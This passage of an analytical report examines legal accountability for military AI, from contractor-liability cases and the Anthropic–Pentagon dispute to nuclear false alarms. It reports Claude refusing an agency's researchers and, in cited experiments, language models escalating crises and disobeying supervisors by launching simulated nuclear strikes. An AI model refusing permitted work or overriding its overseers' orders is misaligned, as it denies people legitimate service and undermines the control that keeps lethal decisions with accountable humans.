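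The families' lawyer could reply that the families sued the companies over the displays, not over the decision to fire. The judges in *Koohi* never asked whether the Navy had chosen those displays. They held that any duty of care towards the people under fire would conflict with federal law, whoever had made the mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court has now rejected a lower court's very similar argument that applying state law to combat in itself conflicts with federal law.

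The families have the better argument about pre-emption, but they might still lose. The Navy may have approved the displays in enough detail to satisfy *Boyle*. A judge could also decide that, under ordinary negligence law, a weapon's maker owes no duty to the people the military aims it at.

A later extension of *Koohi* is more open to question. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, a missile from an American aircraft hit a US Marine vehicle near the Kuwaiti border. The families of the dead Marines claimed that a manufacturing defect had sent the missile off course. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed their case, although he accepted that *Koohi*'s precise holding covered only enemies. He thought that armies at war need weapons quickly more than they need perfect workmanship, and that the government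 could discipline a bad supplier by ending its contracts or prosecuting it.

A missile with a manufacturing defect isn't the missile the government ordered, so its maker's position seems much like Fluor's. After *Hencely*, the fact that the Marines died in combat should no longer be enough to defeat their families' claims. But the judge also relied on the need to keep missile designs secret, and *Hencely* doesn't remove that obstacle.

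Congress could end the uncertainty by statute. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could protect contractors in combat, as it already has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, or limit the protection to companies that were following specific commands.

### Four cases from the valley

In the next four hypothetical cases, the army in the valley and the classifier's developer are both American. No court has decided a case like any of these, so the answers are analysis, not settled law.

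In the first case, Army engineers study the company's test results and write the alert threshold of 0.80 into the contract, because they fear that a missed launcher would kill their own troops. The company builds what they asked for and warns them that it has hardly any pictures of farmland. *Boyle* should protect the company from a claim about the threshold, and that seems right, since the Army made the choice and knew the main risk. The answer would be less clear if the company had proposed 0.80 and a busy official had signed a long document without noticing the number. The first two conditions are meant to ensure that someone in government weighs the risk of missing a launcher against the risk of mistaking a lorry for one, and in that case nobody would have done so.

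The second case involves a stock commercial model. The Army orders, by product name, a program that haulage firms use to recognise vehicles, and an integrator connects it to the targeting platform. This resembles the helicopter with the outward-opening hatch, so *Boyle* probably wouldn't protect the program's developer. But the developer could fairly say that it sold a program for managing lorry parks and never advised anyone to bomb the vehicles it recognised. The integrator is the better company to sue because it knew how the Army would use the program.

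In the third case, the product lead hides the results of the farmland trial from the Army. The company therefore does not meet *Boyle*'s third condition, and the Army never authorised the deception. The families have a strong claim in principle, but they might never be able to present it.

*Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp* (1990) shows why lawsuits against weapons companies can fail. In May 1987 an Iraqi warplane fired on an American frigate, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The administrator of one sailor's estate sued the companies behind the ship's weapons and accused General Dynamics of fraudulently concealing test results. The Secretary of the Navy swore that the evidence would reveal secrets about the ship's defences. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, accepted this and dismissed the case without deciding whether the results had been concealed.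 She also thought a trial would require her to judge the crew's response and the rules for opening fire, which she considered a matter for the President and his commanders.

The government would have similar reasons to keep the launcher classifier secret, since an enemy who knew its weaknesses could hide launchers from it. The privilege belongs to the government, so the Army could choose not to claim it if it felt cheated. If the Army did claim the privilege to protect its secrets, a company that had deceived it might escape liability.

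In the last case, the Army's written instructions allow the program to run only over desert until someone has tested it elsewhere. A company engineer at headquarters extends it to the valley without asking. This case is the closest to *Hencely*. If the program then mistook an American vehicle for a launcher, an injured soldier would have a good chance of getting the claim to trial.

The lorry driver's family would find it harder to win. They could rely on the same disobedience, but a court that still followed *Koohi* would hold that nobody owed the driver a duty of care, because the Army was aiming at his lorry. That distinction is hard to justify, since the engineer's one careless decision exposed both the driver and the soldier to the same danger, and the driver had less to do with the war.

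### Proving that software is defective

Families who get past these defences still have to prove their case. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), which shares its title with Goetze's later paper, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic concluded that civil law would not close the accountability gap for fully autonomous weapons, and called for a ban. *Hencely* has since weakened one of their reasons, that US military contractors were immune from claims about wartime acts, but they also gave others.

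Product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, in which a product departs from its design, from defects in the design itself. When a car's brakes fail, a court can often infer a manufacturing defect, because brakes that work as designed don't fail. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, a civilian's death doesn't support the same inference. The law of war allows some attacks that kill civilians, so the weapon may have done exactly what its designers intended. Courts had also developed the idea for physical faults and seemed not to have applied it to software.

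To prove a design defect, the families would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Human Rights Watch expected this to be difficult because there would be few similar weapons to compare. The problem is smaller for decision-support software. The relatives from flight 655 could have cited the display changes that Admiral Crowe recommended, and the families in the valley could point to the higher threshold or to an interface that kept the score on the screen.

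The families would do better to complain about the missing score than about the threshold, because leaving the score on the screen would not have hidden any launchers. If they complained about the threshold, the company could reply that the higher threshold would have missed five more launchers, which might have killed soldiers. A jury would then have to weigh soldiers' lives against drivers' lives, and after *Boyle* many judges would prefer to leave that decision to the Army.

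Anyone suing one of these companies would need expert witnesses and enough money to sustain a case for several years. A farmer who lives thousands of miles from its headquarters is unlikely to have either without help from a lawyer or a charity.

### Companies that arm other governments

An American developer might instead sell the classifier to a foreign army that it knows is attacking villages. Until recently, the victims' lawyers would have considered the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over some violations of international law. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued Cisco Systems under it, claiming that the company had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them.

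The Supreme Court rejected their claim on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco v. Doe*. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, courts may now hear only the three kinds of claim that the statute's drafters had in mind: piracy, violations of ambassadors' rights, and violations of safe conducts (official guarantees of protected travel). The majority thought that new kinds of claim could disrupt foreign policy, so only Congress should create them. Three justices dissented on this point.

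The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 doesn't allow suits against those who merely aid torture. Vladeck's *The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute* criticises the majority for overruling a unanimous 2004 decision without fully acknowledging it.

The villagers could still sue for wrongful death under the law of an American state or their own country. The company couldn't easily rely on *Boyle*, since no American official chose the design. But the villagers would have to present the company's help with a massacre as negligence or a product defect, and neither describes what was wrong with that help. They have also lost some bargaining power. White & Case notes that victims rarely won cases under the old statute but sometimes obtained settlements worth millions, and it expects such settlements to become less common.

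### Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for risky AI systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer also sold its classifier to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could cover that use, but a family suing over the strike couldn't rely on a breach of the Act.

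The EU's new Product Liability Directive may be more useful. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and contains no general exclusion for military goods. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the company took every care. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. When judging safety, the court can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, which is directly relevant to the kind of weapons that worry Areej.

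In Europe, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect came from obeying a legal requirement. A ministry's contract specification may not count as a legal requirement, so a European supplier might lack the protection that *Boyle* gives an American one.

The Directive will probably help people inside the EU more than people in a war zone. If faulty air-defence software sent a missile into a house in Poland, the residents would have a plausible claim against the software's maker. If the same software killed someone outside the EU, a European court would often have to apply the law of the country where the death occurred. Judges would have to decide how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon, and governments could try to keep the evidence secret.

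### Paying without finding fault

A state can compensate families without making them prove anything about software. The United States offered money to the relatives of those who died on flight 655 while maintaining that it had acted lawfully. Iraq paid about $27.35 million for the 37 sailors who died on the Stark, or roughly $740,000 each. But these payments depended on politics, and a family whose government has less influence than the United States might get nothing.

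Crootof's "war torts" would require states to pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. This makes sense, because the state chose the weapon, has the records and can afford to pay. But her proposal wouldn't cover the strike on the lorry, because an officer approved that strike. If governments adopted the proposal without extending it to decision-support systems, an army could avoid paying by having someone click a button to approve each attack.

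Human Rights Watch objected to no-fault schemes, in which victims have to prove only that they suffered harm. It doubted that many governments would accept one, and argued that compensation without blame would provide little accountability, which includes deterring future harm. This underestimates how well the prospect of paying compensation can deter harm. Suppose the army attacked eight civilian lorries in the valley, each carrying three people. At the rate Iraq paid for the Stark, the ministry would owe the families about $18 million. A ministry that expected such a bill would have good reason to insist on a farmland trial before buying the system.

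The objection is stronger when applied to the developer. If the ministry pays, the product lead who deleted the trial results loses nothing and doesn't have to explain the deletion. The families could sue the product lead's company, but secrecy, distance and cost will stop many of them. It would be better for the state to pay the families promptly and then recover the money from any company that hid a danger or broke its instructions. Unlike the families, the state can examine secret test results.

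The judge in *Bentzlin* trusted the government to discipline its suppliers in much this way. But a ministry may not want to discipline a company if it depends on that company for its next system, or if a trial would reveal that the ministry's own officials never asked about farmland. Someone outside the ministry, such as a public auditor with access to the classified records, should therefore decide whether to pursue the company.

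## Assigning responsibility before use

An auditor who pursues the company over the strike on the pipe lorry starts after three people have died and has to reconstruct each decision from whatever documents survive. The ministry could have settled much of this before the platform reached the valley by writing down who would answer for the threshold, who for using the program over farmland, and who for stopping it if the alerts went wrong. People who know that a board of inquiry may call them have a reason to ask about false alarms while they can still do something about them.

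Naming a responsible officer can make things worse if the officer can't refuse the system and never sees its test results. The ministry has then created a moral crumple zone in advance, a person who will be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Any such arrangement should therefore name a person, give that person enough power and information to prevent harm, and leave a record that someone else can check.

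### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and diplomats adopted it before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

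A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "system" includes the people who work with the software. One way to check is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. If a family were sitting on top of the pipes, the army would have a strong reason to hold its fire, but the classifier would probably still score the lorry at about 0.87, because it learned to detect long loads under tarpaulins. The system as a whole would respond if an officer noticed the family, which is possible with time to order another picture but unlikely in eleven seconds.

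The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to know what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody in the valley example meets this condition, because the product lead knows the test results but hasn't thought about the terrain, while the theatre commander knows the terrain but has seen only the figure of 96 per cent. A telephone call between them might have been enough for one of them to meet the condition.

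On this account, human approval of each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet both conditions if the crew has checked that stretch of sea for other traffic, while the targeting officer's click to approve an attack meets neither.

The definition has two problems. It refers to "relevant" reasons without settling whose reasons count when the commander wants launchers destroyed quickly and the law requires more checking. The law of war can rank some of these reasons, but it doesn't determine how many missed launchers to accept for a safer threshold. Tracing is also too easy to satisfy if the person who understands the system has no say in its use, so power has to be considered separately from knowledge. An engineer who knew all about the farmland problem but had no influence over the sale would be in much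 the same position as Drosihn, the gassing technician acquitted in the Zyklon B trial.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

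A good review could have stopped the launcher classifier. If a lawyer had asked how it performed over farmland and learned that about eight in nine alerts would be wrong, they would have had to advise that attacking on those alerts without a proper check was likely to be indiscriminate. But this would have required the lawyer to think of the question and the developer to have run the trial.

The ministry might also never send the program to a lawyer, because software that recommends targets to an officer is not obviously a weapon, and a government in a hurry can classify it as an information system. A targeting program is better understood as a means or method of warfare, since it helps determine whom the weapons hit.

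Article 36 doesn't specify who carries out the review or whether an unfavourable opinion stops the purchase. Somebody usually signs the opinion, but that person answers for the legal advice, not for what the product lead or the commander does later. States have no duty to publish their reviews and rarely do. Governments could improve accountability with little effort by having each review state the conditions it covers. Moving the program from desert to farmland, or retraining it on officers' approvals, would then require a new review, and anyone who skipped it would be breaking a written rule.

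### Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which sets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, is more specific about who must approve weapons. The 2023 version requires approval from three senior officials for certain weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard the United States uses instead of meaningful human control.

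According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, and training that covers the system's limitations in realistic conditions. The training requirement would have helped more in the valley, because the red symbol there was easy enough to understand.

These approvals do well on the first two questions because they name officials who can stop a programme and who can demand test results. But they cover few systems. The platform in the valley would not count as an autonomous weapon because it recommends targets for an officer to approve. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported an official statement suggesting that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. It pointed out that either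 no programme had qualified or officials had waived the review for those that did. An official who grants a waiver can still be held to account for that decision, but outsiders can ask for a justification only if they learn that the waiver exists.

The June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and, according to CSIS, a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision might compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Annual revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a weapon could pass its early review under one version and reach the field under another, so the record should show which version each official applied.

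American targeting doctrine has a similar gap. The April revision that foresees AI initiating actions also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but NDTV reports that it doesn't provide them.

### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia's 2025 policy on military AI requires an Accountable Officer. This assigns responsibility more directly than the American directive, under which three officials approve a weapon together and each can later blame the other two.

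The officer's place in the organisation determines whether the post does more than that. If the Accountable Officer for the valley platform sat in the procurement branch, they could insist on a farmland trial before the purchase but would not hear that approvals were taking eleven seconds. An officer at the theatre headquarters would see how people used the platform, but only after the ministry had bought it. It would be better for one officer to answer for the purchase and another for the use, with a written handover that lists what the tests did not cover. Officers also change posts every few years, so the record has to show who held the post on a given day and what their predecessor told them.

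*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal terms would govern what the system may do, and software would check those terms each time the system acted. If the launcher classifier were permitted to run only in desert, it would not run in the valley until somebody with authority extended the permission, and the extension would record that person's name.

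The group devised the scheme themselves, and they list empirical validation among the open questions. A registry also doesn't show whether the registered person understood the system. Their legal argument is more useful. They say that people who deploy an unpredictable agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because the legal test is whether they could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. An Accountable Officer who accepts a learning system has accepted that kind of risk, and should insist on the precautions Areej recommends before signing.

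### "Any lawful use"

Contracts also divide responsibility in advance, though lawyers often write them mainly to limit what their client has to pay. A ministry and a developer can agree on where the developer has tested the program, who will retest it and who keeps the logs. The best-known dispute over a military AI contract in 2026, however, was about which uses a supplier may rule out.

Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

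| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth instructs the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the term |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes |
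| 27 August | The California court rules against the designation under one statute |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upholds the designation under the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin found it hard to reconcile that threat with the claim that Anthropic was a danger. The statute in the California case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no sign that the company meant to sabotage anything. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

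The appeals court applied a broader statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. Two of the three judges thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, and found this enough. They relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the statute required malice.

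The refusals are weak evidence about weapons. According to the California record, they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Rao's remark is more persuasive, since nobody can predict everything a language model will do. But it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

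The two rulings are mostly compatible because they interpret different statutes, but they disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, before the full court had announced whether it would grant one (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's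 terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions at issue in the California case.

Other laboratories were more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apparently called "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. Amodei runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of whether the layer works. The layer's usefulness depends on whether it can block a forbidden use and who can switch it off. Hegseth had instructed in January that the contracts themselves should allow any lawful use.

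### Should suppliers set limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who fights badly but not a software company's executives. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If that is accurate, the requirement was a bad idea. An executive would have to rule on an operation in progress without seeing what the military was doing with the model, and wouldn't answer to anyone who could later question the decision publicly. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

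Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can restrict a state's choices without meaning harm, by building refusals into the model, pushing unwanted updates or threatening to withdraw. They want the state to own the logs, the rules for escalating a decision and the final approval, and to be able to replace any supplier's model with another. Their paper promotes their own design and tests nothing, but the advice to keep suppliers replaceable is sound. It also weakens the democratic complaint, because a ministry that can change suppliers loses little when one of them refuses a job.

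Suppliers know things about their products that buyers don't. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The Patriot's programmers should have passed on this kind of knowledge as a written limit on running time. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, but a developer has seen the training data and can learn about failures from many customers.

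That argument supports one of Anthropic's red lines better than the other. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which is an engineering judgement. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company may well be right, but it has no special authority on what the law should permit. Like anyone else, it can decline to take part, and it should expect the customer to go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

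The government was free to accept that offer. By trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, it gave the next supplier a reason to keep quiet about what its model can't do. That incentive conflicts with the contractor defence, which protects a supplier only if it discloses the dangers it knows about.

Neither side's preferred terms do much to assign responsibility. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't name anyone, and the company can neither enforce it technically nor see whether the military obeys it. An "any lawful use" term makes clear that the government chooses the use, but it doesn't identify the official who chooses or give that official any information. It also doesn't cover reliability, since a model can perform badly at a use that is lawful in general. Some of the limits on American autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite or waive.

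A better contract would list the conditions in which the developer has tested the model and the uses for which it thinks the model is unfit. The government could still use the model in other conditions, or for the listed uses, if a named official read the test results and signed a statement accepting the risk. The elected government would keep control of the decision, and an inquiry could identify the official who accepted the risk. A developer that still found such a use unacceptable could refuse the contract before the military came to depend on its model.

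### What the developer can see afterwards

The California record also shows that a developer may have little control over a model after delivering it. Anthropic can't view the military's prompts, and it can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the military then tests and installs. In Bo's terms, Anthropic's control over a deployed version ends at delivery. Its responsibility for that version therefore rests mostly on how it trained and tested the model, what it told the buyer and whether it should have sold the model at all. It can still send a warning if it learns of a fault later.

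After the Minab strike, Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used Claude, which is credible for the same reason. The military's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so only the government could use them to find out what happened.

A military may not always be able to tell whether AI contributed to a strike. The Pentagon reportedly said that it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes in Iraq in 2024. The report is unconfirmed, and officials might have meant either that no logs existed or that nobody could connect the logs to a particular strike. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped to find targets for that month's strikes in Iraq and Syria. If both statements are right, the military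 knew that it was using AI in the campaign but couldn't say which deaths the software had contributed to.

In that situation, naming an Accountable Officer is of limited use, because the officer could accept responsibility for the software and still be unable to tell a grieving family whether it had anything to do with the strike. A fairly simple remedy is that the file on each target should list every program that helped to propose or rank it, with the version, the output and the name of whoever relied on it. Wei and Shu would also log the prompts, any human intervention and the outcome. These entries would have to be created automatically as staff worked, because people preparing a hundred targets in a night won't fill in another form.

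The state should hold the log, as Wei and Shu suggest, since it contains military secrets, but a parliamentary committee or the public auditor should have the right to read it without the army's permission. When the log shows a fault in the model, the developer should receive enough of it to correct the fault. Otherwise the company will keep selling the faulty model to other customers and will be able to say truthfully that it was not informed.

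### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that this responsibility applies throughout a weapon's life. They also agreed that risk assessment should be part of design, development and testing.

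The principles address states and aren't binding, so a developer has to follow them only if a national law or a contract requires it. They also don't specify which human is responsible, so a government could formally comply by assigning all responsibility to the targeting officer.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was a chance to go further. The week before, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked whether it would be another missed opportunity. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan.

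A compromise reached early on 21 November gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and cited the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

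Both reactions are fair. The parties have begun drafting something after ten years of only discussing the subject. But the states whose developers are building many of these weapons can still prevent the result from binding them, and the compromise creates no duties for developers in the meantime. The 2019 principles do not require each state to name the official who approved a weapon for a given setting, or to keep the test results that official relied on. The drafters could use the two years to add both requirements.

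A separate series of summits on responsible military AI covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Around 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, under which humans remain responsible and accountability can never pass to machines. At the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that also encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing, but the United States and China did not sign.

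The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at the first of these summits in 2023, is the text that comes closest to instructing developers. States that endorse it commit to having their military AI built with data sources, design methods and documentation that their own defence staff can audit. It too is voluntary, but if the ministry had taken it seriously, one of its staff would have checked the training pictures and seen that almost all of them showed desert.

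## Algorithms in nuclear warning and command

Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons have mostly agreed that a human should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But a president who is told that missiles are on the way relies on an account that sensors, computers and officers put together in a few minutes. That account depends partly on a choice someone made, perhaps years earlier, about how likely a launch had to be before a program reported one.

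### Four places for software

Software can enter nuclear command at four points, which usually involve different developers and different decisions.

| Place | What the software does | Who programs it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor warning | turns radar echoes or infrared flashes into reports of a launch | makers of the radar or satellite | those who set the threshold for a report; the crew at the site |
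| Attack assessment | combines reports, counts missiles and predicts where they will land | contractors and military programmers | the warning commander, who judges whether the attack is real |
| Advice to leaders | sets out options and their likely results | military planners and, potentially, AI companies | the president |
| Transmission or launch | carries warnings and orders, and checks that orders are genuine | makers of communications and missile systems | the president, then the crews who carry out the order |

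One system can have many developers. The best public description of such a system is *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, was then running 84 computers with over 10 million instructions in total. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. Contractors wrote the communications software, while military and civilian staff did much of the work on the program that processed warnings. The developers therefore included contractors' employees, who answered to their companies, as well as staff who answered to a commander.

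Developers of the first two kinds of software can measure its mistakes by counting the false alarms that sensors produce. Advice is much harder to test. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay in the Defence Horizon Journal, imagines an AI adviser called Prometheus that recommends exploding a small nuclear weapon under the sea as a warning. It estimates a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the enemy and a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation. No state has fired a nuclear weapon as a warning during a war, so those figures could come only from war games and the developer's assumptions. A developer who presents them to a president with such precision misleads her about how much anyone knows, even if the program has no bugs.

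The Soviet Union automated more of the launch process than any other state is known to have. Its engineers designed the Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, to send launch orders to the missile force if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost. According to former Soviet officers, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

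### What outsiders know about AI today

American officials describe AI as an aid to people who make nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon also plans to bring nuclear command into JADC2, a network meant to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI is central to the part of JADC2 that organises and analyses incoming information. Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton are among the companies developing tools for it.

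This doesn't prove that a learned model assesses nuclear attacks, since joining the network might mean little more than sharing communications lines. The public doesn't know which programs process warnings today, whether any of them learned from data, what thresholds they use or how often they are wrong. Governments have a good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew a threshold could try to design an attack that stayed below it. But outsiders therefore can't distinguish a government that keeps AI out of attack assessment from one that uses it and has avoided serious errors by luck.

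Two experiments offer some evidence about language models as advisers. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later experiment with 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Newer models have replaced those tested, and a simulation in which nobody dies may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a real crisis. Still, the experiments give a government reason to test any model it plans to use as an adviser, and to distrust a developer who offers results from ordinary office work instead.

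### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's warnings led to five threat assessment conferences, in which senior officers discuss whether a threat is real. GAO gave the following causes:

| Date | What happened | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launched from a submarine | sensor warning |
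| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live warning computers | attack assessment |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States | attack assessment |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty component put false missile counts into messages to command posts | transmission |

GAO wrote that false reports of launches could occur again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. But it said the November and June failures were preventable.

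On 9 November the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. A phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that same day, according to the group's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. He learned that the alarm was false just before he was due to ring the President. Officers had checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

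An Air Force board spent four months trying to establish what had gone wrong. James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that the board could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO later wrote that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live system. If Hartinger was right about the uncertainty, punishing a technician would have been unfair. But whoever was at fault, it was clear that software tests should not run on the computers that warn of nuclear war. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre, which it could have built earlier.

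The June alarms came from routine messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits. An earlier sign came on 28 May, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At almost the same moment, a screen at a reserve command centre showed 9,000. According to an official account released by the National Security Archive, NORAD began a technical investigation but nobody raised the alert.

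On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200. Displays at the other command centres showed none. Within two minutes, the command had told its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

In testimony to Congress, GAO (1985) blamed a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures. The chip would have done little harm if the designers had used an ordinary test message instead of an attack warning with the numbers set to zero. No program checked that outgoing warnings matched the data NORAD had received. NORAD later fixed both problems and added a display showing its staff what the other command posts were receiving.

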